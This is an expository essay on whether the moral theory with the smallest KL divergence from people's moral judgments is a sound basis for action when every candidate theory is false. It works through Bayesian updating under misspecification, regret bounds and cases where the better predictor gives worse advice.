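# Is the Moral Theory That Best Predicts Our Judgments an Acceptable Fallback When Every Candidate Is False?

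## What is the KL-closest moral theory?

A moral theory is a rule that sorts acts into right and wrong or ranks options by how good they are. According to classical utilitarianism, for example, the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone. According to another theory, lying is wrong whatever the consequences. Many thoughtful people are unsure which theory is correct. A standard way to represent their doubt is to give each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely they think it is to be true. The theories with credence above 0 are the candidate theories, and their credences add up to 1.

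A Bayesian learner revises these credences as evidence comes in. Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the credence in each theory before the evidence (the prior) by the probability of the evidence under that theory, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the new credences (the posterior). Moral evidence usually means people's moral judgments. Suppose the learner starts with equal credence in two theories and asks people, one at a time, about a single act. If theory A is true, 80% of people will judge the act wrong; if theory B is true, 10% will. The first person judges it wrong, so credence in A rises from 0.5 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. The second person finds the act acceptable. That answer has a probability of 20% under A and 90% under B, so credence in A falls to 0.64.

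Now suppose that 90% of people judge the act wrong. Neither theory predicts that number, and Bayes' rule can only move credence among the candidates on the list. With enough answers, nearly all of it will end up on A, the less mistaken of the two. A is the KL-closest theory, meaning that it has the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the actual distribution of the evidence. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. A learner whose candidates are all false tends to end up with nearly all its credence on the KL-closest theory, and it still has to act on something. Whether that theory is an acceptable fallback depends first on what the evidence is, which in this example is people's judgments about the act.

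### From a moral theory to a prediction

Utilitarianism alone implies whether breaking a certain promise is wrong, but not how many people will agree. To predict that, the learner needs an evidence model, a set of assumptions that connects moral theories to the judgments people will make. A very simple one assumes that each person independently gets the moral facts right 80% of the time. A theory on which the act is wrong then predicts that 80% of people will call it wrong, and a theory on which the act is permissible predicts 20%. The part of the evidence model that describes how judgments depart from the moral facts, through noise or bias, is the error model. If the learner changes the 80% to 95%, every prediction changes, even though the theories' moral claims stay the same.

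Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, built a much richer version to explain how children pick up the morality of the people around them. For their purposes a moral theory is a set of weights on six kinds of relationship that can give one person a reason to care about another's welfare: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (one's own friends and neighbours) and indirect reciprocity (a wider cooperative community). The value that person i sees in an outcome is

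U = (1 − γ) · (i's own welfare) + γ · Σ α(j) · (welfare of person j)

Here γ is 1 minus the weight on self, and α(j) is the sum of the weights of all the relationships between i and j, plus a term for personal attachments that the principles do not cover. Each setting of the weights is a different theory, so the candidates form a continuous space instead of a short list. For example, someone who puts all the weight on self ignores other people, and moving weight from kin to all people makes a person less partial.

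The learner assumes that a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × expected value of the option), where β measures how reliably people follow their own values. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the option they value most. The learner can then use Bayes' rule to update the weights after observing people's decisions and judgments.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran the model on a simulated society of 20 people, with up to 2,000 observed decisions, all different. The learner mostly observed its own kin and in-group, as a child would. It quickly inferred the weights for those people, but its estimates for the out-group remained very uncertain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe the particular mathematical forms as provisional.

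Their model is a psychological one. It describes a learner that infers the weights other people hold, then sets its own by aligning them with the people it values and with its own attachments. The model doesn't define any setting of the weights as correct, so a learner that wants to know which moral theory is true has to add the assumption that people's judgments carry information about the moral facts. The true theory may also not be among the candidates, even though there are infinitely many of them. No setting of these weights represents a right that no amount of welfare can outweigh, so if such rights exist, every candidate is false.

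### Measuring the distance

For evidence with finitely many possible outcomes, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, give the divergence in this form:

D(q, p) = Σ q(z) · ln( q(z) / p(z) )

The sum runs over the possible judgments z. The actual frequency of each judgment is q(z), and p(z) is the probability that the theory, with its evidence model, gave it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the case above, where 90% of people judge the act wrong, the two theories come out as follows:

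A (predicts 80%): 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.2) = 0.106 − 0.069 = 0.037 nats

B (predicts 10%): 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.978 − 0.220 = 1.758 nats

These figures can be read as a penalty per judgment. A forecaster who knew the true frequency would assign each judgment, on geometric average, about 1.04 times the probability that A assigns it and about 5.8 times the probability that B assigns it. The divergence is zero only when the predicted probabilities match the actual ones. It is infinite when a theory assigns zero probability to a judgment that some people make. A moral theory therefore needs an error model, because without one a single dissenting judgment would rule it out.

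The formula uses predicted probabilities, which depend on the evidence model as well as the moral theory. Suppose a theory in the Kleiman-Weiner space puts weight 0.5 on self, 0.4 on all people and 0.1 on kin, and a person can give up one unit of welfare so that a stranger gains five. Under this theory, helping is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 0.5, and doing nothing is worth 0. The theory predicts that 62% of people will help if β is 1, and 88% if β is 4. If 90% actually help, the divergence is 0.199 nats when β is 1 and 0.002 when β is 4. This hundredfold difference comes entirely from β, the assumption about how consistent people are.

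Which theory is KL-closest also depends on the case mix, meaning how often each kind of case occurs in the evidence. Suppose the evidence contains disputes within families and disputes between strangers, and in both kinds 90% of people judge the act in question wrong. One theory predicts 80% for the family cases and 60% for the strangers, and a rival predicts the reverse. A prediction of 80% has a divergence of 0.037 nats, and a prediction of 60% has a divergence of 0.226. If four-fifths of the evidence concerns families, the first theory is closer, with an average of 0.075 nats against 0.188. If four-fifths concerns strangers, the rival is closer by the same margin, even though the theories and people's opinions are unchanged. A theory is therefore KL-closest only relative to an evidence model and a case mix, and a learner who saw as lopsided a sample as the simulated child did could call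 a theory KL-closest only for that sample.

### What updating does when every candidate is false

Statisticians call a model misspecified when nothing in it matches the process that produces the data. For the moral learner, this means that no candidate theory, combined with its evidence model, gives the true probabilities of people's judgments. The fault may lie in the moral theories, the error model or both. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes this problem from a badly chosen prior, and notes that in models with finitely many parameters the prior matters less as the sample grows. More survey answers will therefore make up for a learner's initial bias among the candidates, but not for a missing candidate.

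The condition is probably common. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, say that every model used in social science is false, and that they have never seen one come close to including all the systematic influences on its subject. They also point out that a strict Bayesian learner can only come to believe what it already believed to some degree. Their remarks concern statistical models of subjects such as voters, but a set of moral theories with an error model attached is also a statistical model, of how people will answer moral questions, and it would be surprising if it did better.

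The pull towards the KL-closest candidate follows in a few steps. After t judgments, the probability that a theory gave to the whole record is the product of the probabilities it gave to each judgment. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by t turns the sum into an average. If f(z) is the share of judgments of type z observed so far, Fudenberg and colleagues show that this average can take the form

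average log-probability = Σ f(z) · ln p(z) = −D(f, p) + Σ f(z) · ln f(z)

The last term does not mention the theory, so it is the same for every candidate. The candidate that gave the record the highest probability is therefore always the one with the smallest divergence from the observed shares. By the law of large numbers the observed shares approach the actual ones as the record grows, provided the judgments are independent and come from a stable population. For two candidates this gives

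posterior odds of A over B = prior odds × exp( t · [ D(f, B) − D(f, A) ] )

where D(f, A) is the divergence of A's predictions from the observed shares. In the running example the gap between the theories is 1.721 nats, so each judgment multiplies the odds on A by about 5.6 on average. Ten judgments, nine of them "wrong", favour A by about 30 million to one. A learner who began with odds of a million to one against A would reach even odds after about eight.

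This formula depends only on the gap between the divergences. Two theories at 5.0 and 5.1 nats produce the same odds as two at 0.0 and 0.1, although the first two predict people's judgments very badly and one of the second two predicts them perfectly. A posterior close to 1 therefore measures how far the leading theory is ahead of the other candidates, not how well it fits.

Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a set he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, on what the prior allows and on the actual distribution of the observations. In the modern restatement by Fudenberg and colleagues, the carrier is the set of candidates with the lowest KL divergence, and when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the credence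 in any neighbourhood of that set goes to 1. They also show that, when there are finitely many outcomes and the prior does not neglect any region it covers, the credence outside such a neighbourhood shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, except in records whose probability also shrinks exponentially.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters. Their main theorem assumes that

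1. the observations are independent draws from a single fixed distribution;
2. at least one candidate lies at a finite divergence from that distribution;
3. the prior puts enough credence close to the best candidate;
4. the space of candidates is not too complex, as measured by the number of pieces needed to cover it.

The last two conditions are easy to meet for a short list of moral theories, where it is more or less enough that the best candidate has some credence. They can't be taken for granted in large spaces of theories. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior puts credence on every KL neighbourhood of the best candidate, but the posterior need not settle there under the measure of distance that interests the statistician.

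The first condition is the most likely to fail for moral evidence. People copy one another's opinions, so their answers are not independent. Opinions also change over time. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage within a generation, and a learner who collects judgments across such a change is not sampling from one fixed distribution. Gelman and Shalizi describe an extension that covers some kinds of dependent data by replacing the divergence with a long-run average per observation. The meaning of "closest" then depends on which period of moral history the average includes.

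When the candidates form a continuous space, as the weights do, the posterior narrows around a single best-fitting value, called the pseudo-true value, but the posterior's width is unreliable. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, work through a model that assumes observations scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the margin of error for the mean should be three times as wide as the one the Bayesian reports. Similarly, a learner whose error model underestimates how much people disagree would be too confident about which weight fits best, apart from any question of whether that weight is morally right.

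### When two candidates tie

Several candidates may tie for closest. Kleijn and van der Vaart distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, the candidates agree about everything that ever turns up in the data and differ only about what does not, so the data never change the prior odds between them. Two moral theories could easily agree about every case on which anyone has been asked for a judgment but disagree about, say, how to weigh the interests of people born ten thousand years from now. More judgments about the familiar cases would not help us decide between them.

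In the other kind of tie, the candidates make different predictions that are equally bad. Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example they call somewhat artificial, in which the truth is a bell curve centred on 0 but the model allows only curves centred at −1 or below, or at 1 or above. An example from Fudenberg and colleagues carries over directly to moral judgments. One theory predicts that 25% of people will judge an act wrong, another predicts 75%, and opinion is in fact evenly split. Each "wrong" triples the odds on the second theory, and each "not wrong" divides them by three. If the odds start even and the answers strictly alternate, beginning with "wrong", the odds switch between 3 to 1 and even forever.

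Real answers arrive in random order rather than alternating, so the lead of one answer over the other fluctuates. After 100 answers, a lead of ten (55 to 45) is ordinary, and it already gives odds of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000 to 1. The learner is then practically certain of one theory, though a different hundred people could as easily have made it certain of the other. The blog post *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) compares the outcome to the toss of a fair coin. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) makes the same point about two equally bad candidates, and adds that in larger models a poor candidate is more likely to come out ahead for a time. The leading theory can also change. Berk's paper contains an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed division of credence over the carrier, and Gelman and Shalizi note that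 the posterior can alternate between the tied candidates forever.

An exact tie may be rare, but near-ties are enough to cause trouble in practice. Biologists who use Bayesian methods to reconstruct evolutionary trees have long noticed implausibly high probabilities for particular trees. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) traces these to comparing models that are nearly equally wrong, where the method assigns one a high probability and rejects the rest. When the gap in divergence is small, the better candidate wins eventually, but this may require a far larger sample than the one available. Since the main moral theories have each survived centuries of comparison with common opinion, I don't expect any of them to lead the others by the 1.7 nats of the running example.

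### False by what standard?

Calling a moral theory false assumes some standard that its verdicts can fail to meet. For moral realists, the standard is a set of moral facts that hold whatever anyone believes. For others, it is the judgments that people would reach after full information and long reflection. The fallback problem requires some such standard, but not a choice between these two. Someone who rejects every such standard can still rank moral theories by how well they predict opinion, but cannot make sense of the worry that the best predictor gives bad advice. The worry is much smaller for someone who holds that an act is wrong just when most people judge it wrong, because the judgments used as evidence are then nearly the same as the standard.

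On any view between these two, a theory's fit with the evidence is separate from its truth. A false theory could even predict people's judgments perfectly if people shared its mistakes.

False candidates can be compared by predictive closeness, which is how well they predict the judgments in the evidence, or by practical closeness, which is how small the loss would be, by the standard of the true theory, if someone acted on them. KL divergence measures predictive closeness, and Bayes' rule tracks it. Gelman and Shalizi make a similar distinction for scientists. They note that the candidates on which the posterior concentrates may or may not give accurate values for the quantities a researcher cares about, and that the damage can range "from non-existent to profound". The moral learner cares about what to do, but the KL formula weights each kind of case only by how often it occurs in the evidence,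 not by how much is lost when it is decided wrongly.

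## Why might the best-predicting theory be good enough to act on?

A false theory may be good enough to act on if it is practically close to the true one, and there are at least three ways to measure practical closeness. The simplest is to find the share of cases in which both theories recommend the same act, but this measure gives every disagreement equal weight. Suppose one theory agrees with the true theory in 98 cases out of 100, and each of its two mistakes causes a death, while another agrees in only 80 cases, but its twenty mistakes are minor acts of rudeness. The first theory is closer to the true one by this measure, despite the two deaths.

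One can also compare how the theories rank all the options. If the true order of four options is A, B, C, D and a false theory gives B, A, C, D, the two agree on five of the six pairs, but a learner who follows the false theory picks the wrong option. A theory that gives A, D, C, B agrees on only three pairs but picks the right one. If A is unavailable, though, a learner who follows that theory picks D, the worst option. If a false theory ranks all the options in the true order, the learner picks the best one available. *STARC* (2023), a study of how to measure differences between reward functions (numerical scores for an agent's behaviour), treats two of them as equivalent exactly when they rank all policies in the same order, where a policy is a full plan of what to do in each situation.

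Regret is the value of the best available act minus the value of the act chosen, both judged by the true theory. Suppose a learner can give up one unit of its own welfare so that a stranger gains b units. Under the true theory, a stranger's welfare counts a quarter as much as one's own, so helping is right when b is above 4. Under the KL-closest theory, the weight is a fifth, so the threshold is 5. If b is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the same act is right under both theories in 90% of cases. In the rest, the learner wrongly refuses to help, but the regret is never more than a quarter of a unit. Average regret over all cases is 0.0125 units. Perfect decisions would gain 0.45 units per case compared with never helping, so acting on the false theory achieves about 97% of the possible gain.

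Even with a measure of closeness, we still need a standard for how close is close enough. Low expected regret is one standard, but it can treat a rare disaster as no worse than many small losses. A theory that is right in 999,999 cases and loses a million units in the next has the same average regret as one that loses one unit every time. Someone who cares more about the disaster will insist on a fallback that makes no catastrophic error, even if it does slightly worse in ordinary cases.

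A more lenient standard compares the theory with what the learner would otherwise do, such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The theory in the helping example easily meets this standard, since never helping forgoes all 0.45 units. A theory that often led to irreversible harm might not meet it, even if it was the best candidate.

It also matters whether the learner can justify its decisions to the people they affect, which depends on its reasons as well as the results. Someone who loses a home because of a decision may not be satisfied to hear that the theory behind it is false but predicts public opinion better than the other false theories. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) similarly distinguishes appropriate acts from right ones. One option is more appropriate than another when a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs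 would prefer it. An appropriate act can still be wrong by the true theory, so a learner might have good reasons for using a fallback that turns out to have high regret.

### Putting regret on a scale

A ranking of options isn't enough to calculate regret. Some theories only put options in order, and for these it makes no sense to ask how much worse a mistake is than the best option. MacAskill and colleagues contrast them with theories that have an interval scale, on which the gap between A and B can be, for example, twice the gap between B and C. An interval scale has no natural unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This wouldn't matter if the learner knew the true theory, because every candidate's regret would be in that theory's units. But the learner doesn't know which theory is true, so to estimate expected regret it has to average over several that might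 be, and their units have to match.

One way to judge how bad it would be to follow the wrong theory is to evaluate the outcome by a rival theory's standard. Suppose following a theory that values total welfare would lead to a world of 50 billion people with a welfare of 10 each, while following one that values average welfare would lead to a world of 500 million people with a welfare of 20 each. By the total standard, the smaller world is only a fiftieth as valuable as the larger one. If extinction has a value of 0, a gamble with a 95% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of the larger world is better by that standard than the certainty of the smaller world. Most people would refuse the gamble, since both worlds seem very good. Someone who is still unsure between the theories has little reason to rely on either one alone to judge the damage. Averaging the two theories' scores for each outcome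 would be less extreme, but the scores would need a common unit.

It is unclear where that unit should come from. MacAskill and colleagues quote an argument by the philosopher Brian Hedden, who supposes that one unit of average welfare is worth the same as one unit of total welfare. The choice then depends almost entirely on the total theory, because its numbers are much larger. For example, a policy that raises the population from 6 to 24 billion and halves average happiness has the higher expected value unless the agent is more than 99.99999999% confident in the average theory.

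Some comparisons are easier, such as the one MacAskill and colleagues describe between two forms of utilitarianism. One counts only humans, and the other counts all sentient creatures, with an animal's life worth half a human's. The natural method holds the value of a human life fixed. A world of 100 humans then scores 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises its score to 500 on the all-sentient theory. A structural method ignores what the theories are about and, in one version, gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. The all-sentient scores then shrink from 100 and 500 to 20 and 100.

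The choice between these methods can change which mistake is worse. Suppose a learner can save either 100 humans or 800 animals. On the natural method, saving the humans loses 300 if animals count, and saving the animals loses 100 if they don't. On the structural method, these losses are 60 and 100. MacAskill and colleagues reject structural methods, partly because a person who comes to believe that animals matter would reasonably conclude that more is at stake than before. They also reject the sceptical view that value is never comparable across theories, and conclude that it sometimes is but may not always be.

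They also argue that two theories can agree on every ranking and differ only in how much is at stake. Someone who has always valued family above strangers might decide that family ties add no moral value, or that everyone deserves the concern she had reserved for family. Both changes lead her to treat all people equally, but everyone's welfare matters more after the second. Evidence about which acts people judge right would not distinguish these views. The evidence model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues would not distinguish them either, because in it choices depend on value multiplied by β, the reliability of the chooser. Doubling every value and halving β leaves every prediction the same. A learner could therefore predict people's choices perfectly and still be unable to determine how serious its mistakes are.

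*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), a study of learning reward functions from behaviour, avoids the problem by measuring regret relative to the range of values that the true reward function allows. A regret of 0.2 then means losing a fifth of the gap between the best and worst policies. This measure shows how much of the attainable value a learner secures, but not how serious the loss is.

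### The case for the fallback

People have to act before they know which moral theory is true. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20, which would buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. If she waits for philosophers to settle the matter, the children go without the nets, so she has to justify waiting as she would any other option.

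The learner also needs some basis for choosing among its candidates, and predictive fit is the evidence it has, since no instrument detects moral facts directly. If people's judgments carry any information about those facts, predicting the judgments badly counts against a theory. Elegance or simplicity could break a tie, but a learner that ignored fit altogether might choose an elegant theory that permits torture for fun.

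Nor does the learner have to believe that one of its candidates is true in order to go on updating. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* describes a justification of Bayes' rule that drops this assumption. Bayes' rule gives the credences that minimise the sum

average of −ln(probability of the evidence under each theory) + KL divergence of the new credences from the prior

where the average uses the new credences as weights. The first term penalises credence in theories that predicted the evidence badly, and the other penalises moving far from the prior. Someone who accepts this sum as a good measure of how well credences suit the evidence can use Bayes' rule while knowing that every candidate is false.

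A simple theory can be worth keeping even when it is only approximate. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) defends such models in statistics because they let experts contribute what they know and show policy makers how the parts of a problem are related. Their simple assumptions also help keep them from fitting accidents in one data set. A moral theory has similar advantages over a table of opinion polls. It covers cases on which nobody has been polled, and it gives reasons that the people affected can examine and dispute.

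In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers makes the most direct philosophical argument that a false moral theory can be useful. She compares much of normative ethics to model-building in science. Biologists have no exceptionless law of cell membranes, but they can use a model to predict when substances will pass through. A moral model similarly takes the descriptive facts of a case and predicts what is right or wrong. It can be false because it simplifies or leaves things out, and still predict accurately and guide action.

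In one of her examples, a utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that actually produces the most welfare. A rival theory requires the act that produces the most welfare as far as the agent can reasonably foresee. On the utilitarian's view, the rival theory is false, since unforeseen consequences sometimes make its verdicts wrong. But nobody can act on consequences they can't foresee, so the rival theory is a very good model for deciding what to do.

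Powers's main concern is that philosophers fit moral models too closely to doubtful judgments. She calls a model accurate when its predictions match the moral facts, but the KL-closest theory is the one that best matches people's judgments, which may differ from those facts. She admits that it is unclear how to check a model against the moral facts and sets the question aside. Her argument therefore shows that a false theory can be a good guide, but not that the theory that best predicts people's judgments is one.

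The helping example adds a reason for optimism. If a theory has the right form but gets a weight slightly wrong, its verdict changes only when the options are nearly equal in value, so little value is lost. This isn't true of a theory that leaves out a whole consideration. For example, a theory of welfare weights doesn't include absolute rights, so acting on it may violate them even when it ranks one option far above the other.

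### From good predictions to good decisions

There is also a mathematical guarantee under certain conditions. Suppose a decision depends on an outcome z, which has actual probability q(z) and predicted probability p(z). Let L(a, z) be the loss from act a when the outcome is z, and suppose every loss lies between 0 and M. The learner chooses â, the act with the lowest expected loss under p. The best choice is a*, the act with the lowest expected loss under q.

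The proof uses the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |q(z) − p(z)|

which is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and p give to any event. For theory A in the running example, which predicts 80% where the actual figure is 90%, the distance is 0.1. Replacing p with q shifts an amount of probability equal to TV from some outcomes to others. Since no two losses differ by more than M, the expected loss of any act changes by at most M · TV.

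Writing E_q and E_p for expected loss under the actual and predicted probabilities, the regret is

E_q(â) − E_q(a*) = [E_q(â) − E_p(â)] + [E_p(â) − E_p(a*)] + [E_p(a*) − E_q(a*)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because â is the best act under p. Each of the others is at most M · TV. Regret is therefore at most 2M · TV, a result that Jewson and colleagues also give for utilities bounded by 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV is at most √(KL/2). Combining the two gives

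regret ≤ 2M · TV ≤ M · √(2 · KL)

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves the same bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The bound holds for any decision problem with bounded losses, provided the predicted outcomes are the ones the decision depends on.

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, regret is at most 0.2M, and it can be that large. Suppose a town must choose between a statue and an arch as a memorial, and each resident objects to exactly one of them. The only loss is proportional to the number of residents who object to the one the town builds, and it equals M if they all do. In fact 60% object to the arch, but a theory predicts just under 50%, a divergence of about 0.02 nats. A council that follows the theory builds the arch and upsets 60% of residents instead of 40%, so its regret is 0.2M.

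The guarantee weakens quickly as predictions get worse. At 0.5 nats the bound reaches M, which is no guarantee at all, since no act can lose more. Theory B in the running example, at 1.758 nats, is far beyond this point. As *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes, Pinsker's inequality itself becomes empty at 2 nats, where it allows a total variation distance of 1, the largest there is. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024), which bounds the welfare cost of a false model in economics, therefore uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead:

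TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

This limit never exceeds 1, but it doesn't improve the regret guarantee. 2M · TV is informative only when TV is below a half, and Pinsker's inequality is tighter in that range.

Low divergence guarantees low regret under these conditions, but it isn't necessary for it. Suppose 1% of people dissent from a common judgment. One theory gives dissent a probability of one in ten billion, and a rival gives it 15%. The rival has the lower KL divergence, 0.124 nats against 0.174, because the logarithmic penalty for the first theory's near-zero probability is so large. But the first theory's total variation distance is only 0.01, which guarantees regret of at most 0.02M, while the rival's is 0.14, which guarantees only that regret is at most 0.28M. Jewson and colleagues warn that in such cases a model can receive very little credence even though it would lead to nearly optimal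 decisions.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires a distance between reward functions to be small if and only if worst-case regret is low. The distances in *STARC* meet this requirement, but they compare the reward functions themselves, so a learner would need the true one to calculate them.

### What the guarantee assumes

The most demanding assumption is that losses depend on the same outcomes that the theory predicts. This is true of the memorial by design, because only people's objections matter there. Usually, though, the learner predicts judgments in order to find out something else, such as whether an act is wrong. For theory A, at 0.037 nats, the formula gives a bound of 0.27M. But if the act most people call wrong is permissible, and refusing to do it means losing M, a learner that acts on theory A refuses and loses the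 full M. The bound does not cover this loss, because the loss depends on whether the act is wrong, not on how many people call it wrong.

The proof also uses the same loss function throughout. Its decision-maker has the right values but the wrong probabilities, like a doctor who wants the patient to recover but misjudges the odds. A learner with a false moral theory may have the wrong values too. Extending the guarantee to moral mistakes would require another assumption, about how closely people's judgments follow the moral facts.

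The divergence must also cover everything on which a single decision depends. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a service that recommends two films to a viewer of unknown taste and wants at least one to please. Two middling films each have a 62% chance of pleasing, but there is a better than 10% chance that the viewer likes neither. Two specialised films each have a 50% chance, but one of them is almost certain to please because each suits one of the two possible types of viewer. Predictions about each film separately don't show that the specialised pair is the better choice. Even when outcomes are independent, their divergences add up. If a decision depends on the judgments of 25 people and the theory is off by 0.02 nats for each, the total is 0.5 nats, which is too large for the guarantee to hold.

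Later decisions must have the same mix of cases as the evidence, since a low average divergence can hide poor predictions for cases that are rare in the evidence but common later. If all these conditions hold, the bound is more useful for some standards of acceptability than for others. It limits expected regret, and it shows that the theory is better than inaction if doing nothing would lose more than the bound allows. It doesn't rule out catastrophe, because regret can average 0.2M even if one decision in five loses all of M. It also gives the people affected no reason to accept the theory's values.

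Finally, losses must have an upper limit. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) calls this reasonable for almost all applied problems, and it is reasonable for choosing a memorial. Some moral theories set no such limit, such as those that add up welfare over any number of possible people, and for them the bound is infinite. Even a finite limit may leave the bound too high to be useful. If a decision could cost 8 billion lives, a divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees only that the expected loss from using the theory is at most 1.6 billion lives. Cutting the divergence to a hundredth of that reduces the bound only to a tenth, or 160 million lives, because the bound depends on the square root of the divergence. Reducing the bound to one life would require a divergence below 10⁻²⁰ nats, and a learner would need on the order of 10²⁰ judgments to tell such a theory from a perfect predictor.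 The actual regret could be far smaller than the bound, but the learner couldn't infer that from predictive fit alone.

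## How can the better predictor give the worse advice?

A Bayesian learner can settle on the more harmful of two theories even when its evidence is good, meaning that in every case most people judge correctly.

### Frequency and stakes

Suppose two new theories, again called A and B, disagree about when it is wrong to lie. According to A, lying is wrong unless it comforts the person who hears the lie, while according to B, it is always wrong. In 95% of the cases in the evidence, someone lies for personal gain, and both theories correctly imply that this is wrong. In 4%, someone praises a disappointing present to spare the giver's feelings. This is permissible, so only A is right. In the last 1%, a doctor comforts a patient by hiding an illness that prompt treatment would cure. This is wrong, so only B is right.

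Suppose 90% of people give the right verdict in every case, and each theory predicts that 90% will give the verdict it implies. Where a theory is right, its prediction is perfect and its divergence is zero. Where it is wrong, it predicts 10% for a verdict that 90% of people give, the same mistake that had a divergence of 1.758 nats in the running example. Averaging over all the cases gives

A (wrong in 1%): 0.01 × 1.758 = 0.0176 nats

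B (wrong in 4%): 0.04 × 1.758 = 0.0703 nats

A is the KL-closest theory, by 0.0527 nats per judgment, so after 100 judgments on randomly chosen cases the odds typically favour A by exp(5.27), or about 195 to 1. Nearly all of this advantage comes from about five judgments, because the theories make the same prediction about selfish lies. Each answer about a present or a doctor multiplies or divides the odds by 9. With so few informative answers, B still has roughly a 9% chance of being ahead after 100 judgments. After 1,000, B has almost no chance of being ahead, and the typical odds on A are about 8 × 10²² to 1.

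Now suppose that a minor error, such as hurting someone's feelings over a present, costs 1, and a grave one, such as leaving the patient untreated, costs 1,000. If later decisions have the same case mix as the evidence, the average regret per decision is

A: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10

B: 0.04 × 1 = 0.04

The better predictor does 250 times as much harm. More evidence of the same kind only makes the learner more certain of it.

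KL divergence counts errors by frequency, and regret counts them by frequency times stakes. If f(k) is the share of cases of kind k, then for any theory T

divergence = Σ f(k) · (T's divergence in cases of kind k)

regret = Σ f(k) · (loss from following T in cases of kind k)

Only the second sum includes the stakes. If the harm from the doctor's lie were a million instead of a thousand, A's divergence would still be 0.0176 nats. The difference in stakes could also be smaller. B errs four times as often as A, so it is the better guide whenever a grave error does more than four times as much harm as a minor one.

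If people agree more about grave cases, A's mistakes there add more to its divergence, which helps B slightly. If 99.9% of people condemn the doctor, and both theories' error models allow for this greater agreement, A's total divergence rises to 0.0689 nats, still just below B's. Agreement also isn't a reliable sign of high stakes, since nearly everyone condemns pushing into a queue, while people may be divided about a decision to go to war.

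Engineers have met the same problem in model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to choose its actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which the likelihood a model gave to the next observation did not always correlate with how well the program performed its task. A model can be wrong about most situations and still serve a particular task well, or be accurate overall but too inaccurate in the few situations that decide success. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), describes several families of remedies but leaves open how best to learn the model. These engineers can at least notice when good predictions lead to bad performance, because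 they have a score for the task, which the moral learner lacks.

### Familiar cases and extreme ones

Theories can also agree about every familiar case and disagree about unfamiliar ones. For example, the theories of total and average welfare from the previous section, which philosophers call the total view and the average view, rank options identically when the number of people is fixed, because the total is the average multiplied by that number. Judgments about tax, hospital or charity policies that don't change the size of the population therefore can't show which view is the better predictor.

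The views disagree when the number of people can change, as they did over the worlds of 50 billion and 500 million people. If a learner's credence in one view depends on its prior or on a few odd cases, then which population it would create depends on that same accident.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a similar split between theories of wellbeing. Some philosophers think that only conscious experience matters, others that satisfying people's preferences matters, and others that knowledge and friendship are valuable in themselves. These theories now give similar practical advice, because money, education and health usually help people according to all of them. But a civilisation that could design new kinds of beings might fill the world with creatures in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends. This could be close to ideal if only experience matters,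 but it could lose nearly all the value the world might have had if knowledge and friendship matter too.

People's judgments about populations fit neither the total view nor the average view. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 213 people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100, the top of a happiness scale, with larger but less happy ones. The total view favours the larger population in each of these comparisons, and the average view the smaller. On average, participants leaned towards 100,000 people at +90 and were close to neutral about 100,000 at +70. They preferred the original 1,000 to 100,000 people at +50, and even to a billion at +50.

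Suppose these average leanings are correct. A learner that has mostly seen comparisons like the one at +90 will find the total view KL-closest. Given a choice between 1,000 people at +100 and a billion at +50, it will then pick the billion, against the judgments its theory is supposed to summarise. A learner that has seen more comparisons at +50 would favour the average view and make the opposite mistake at +90.

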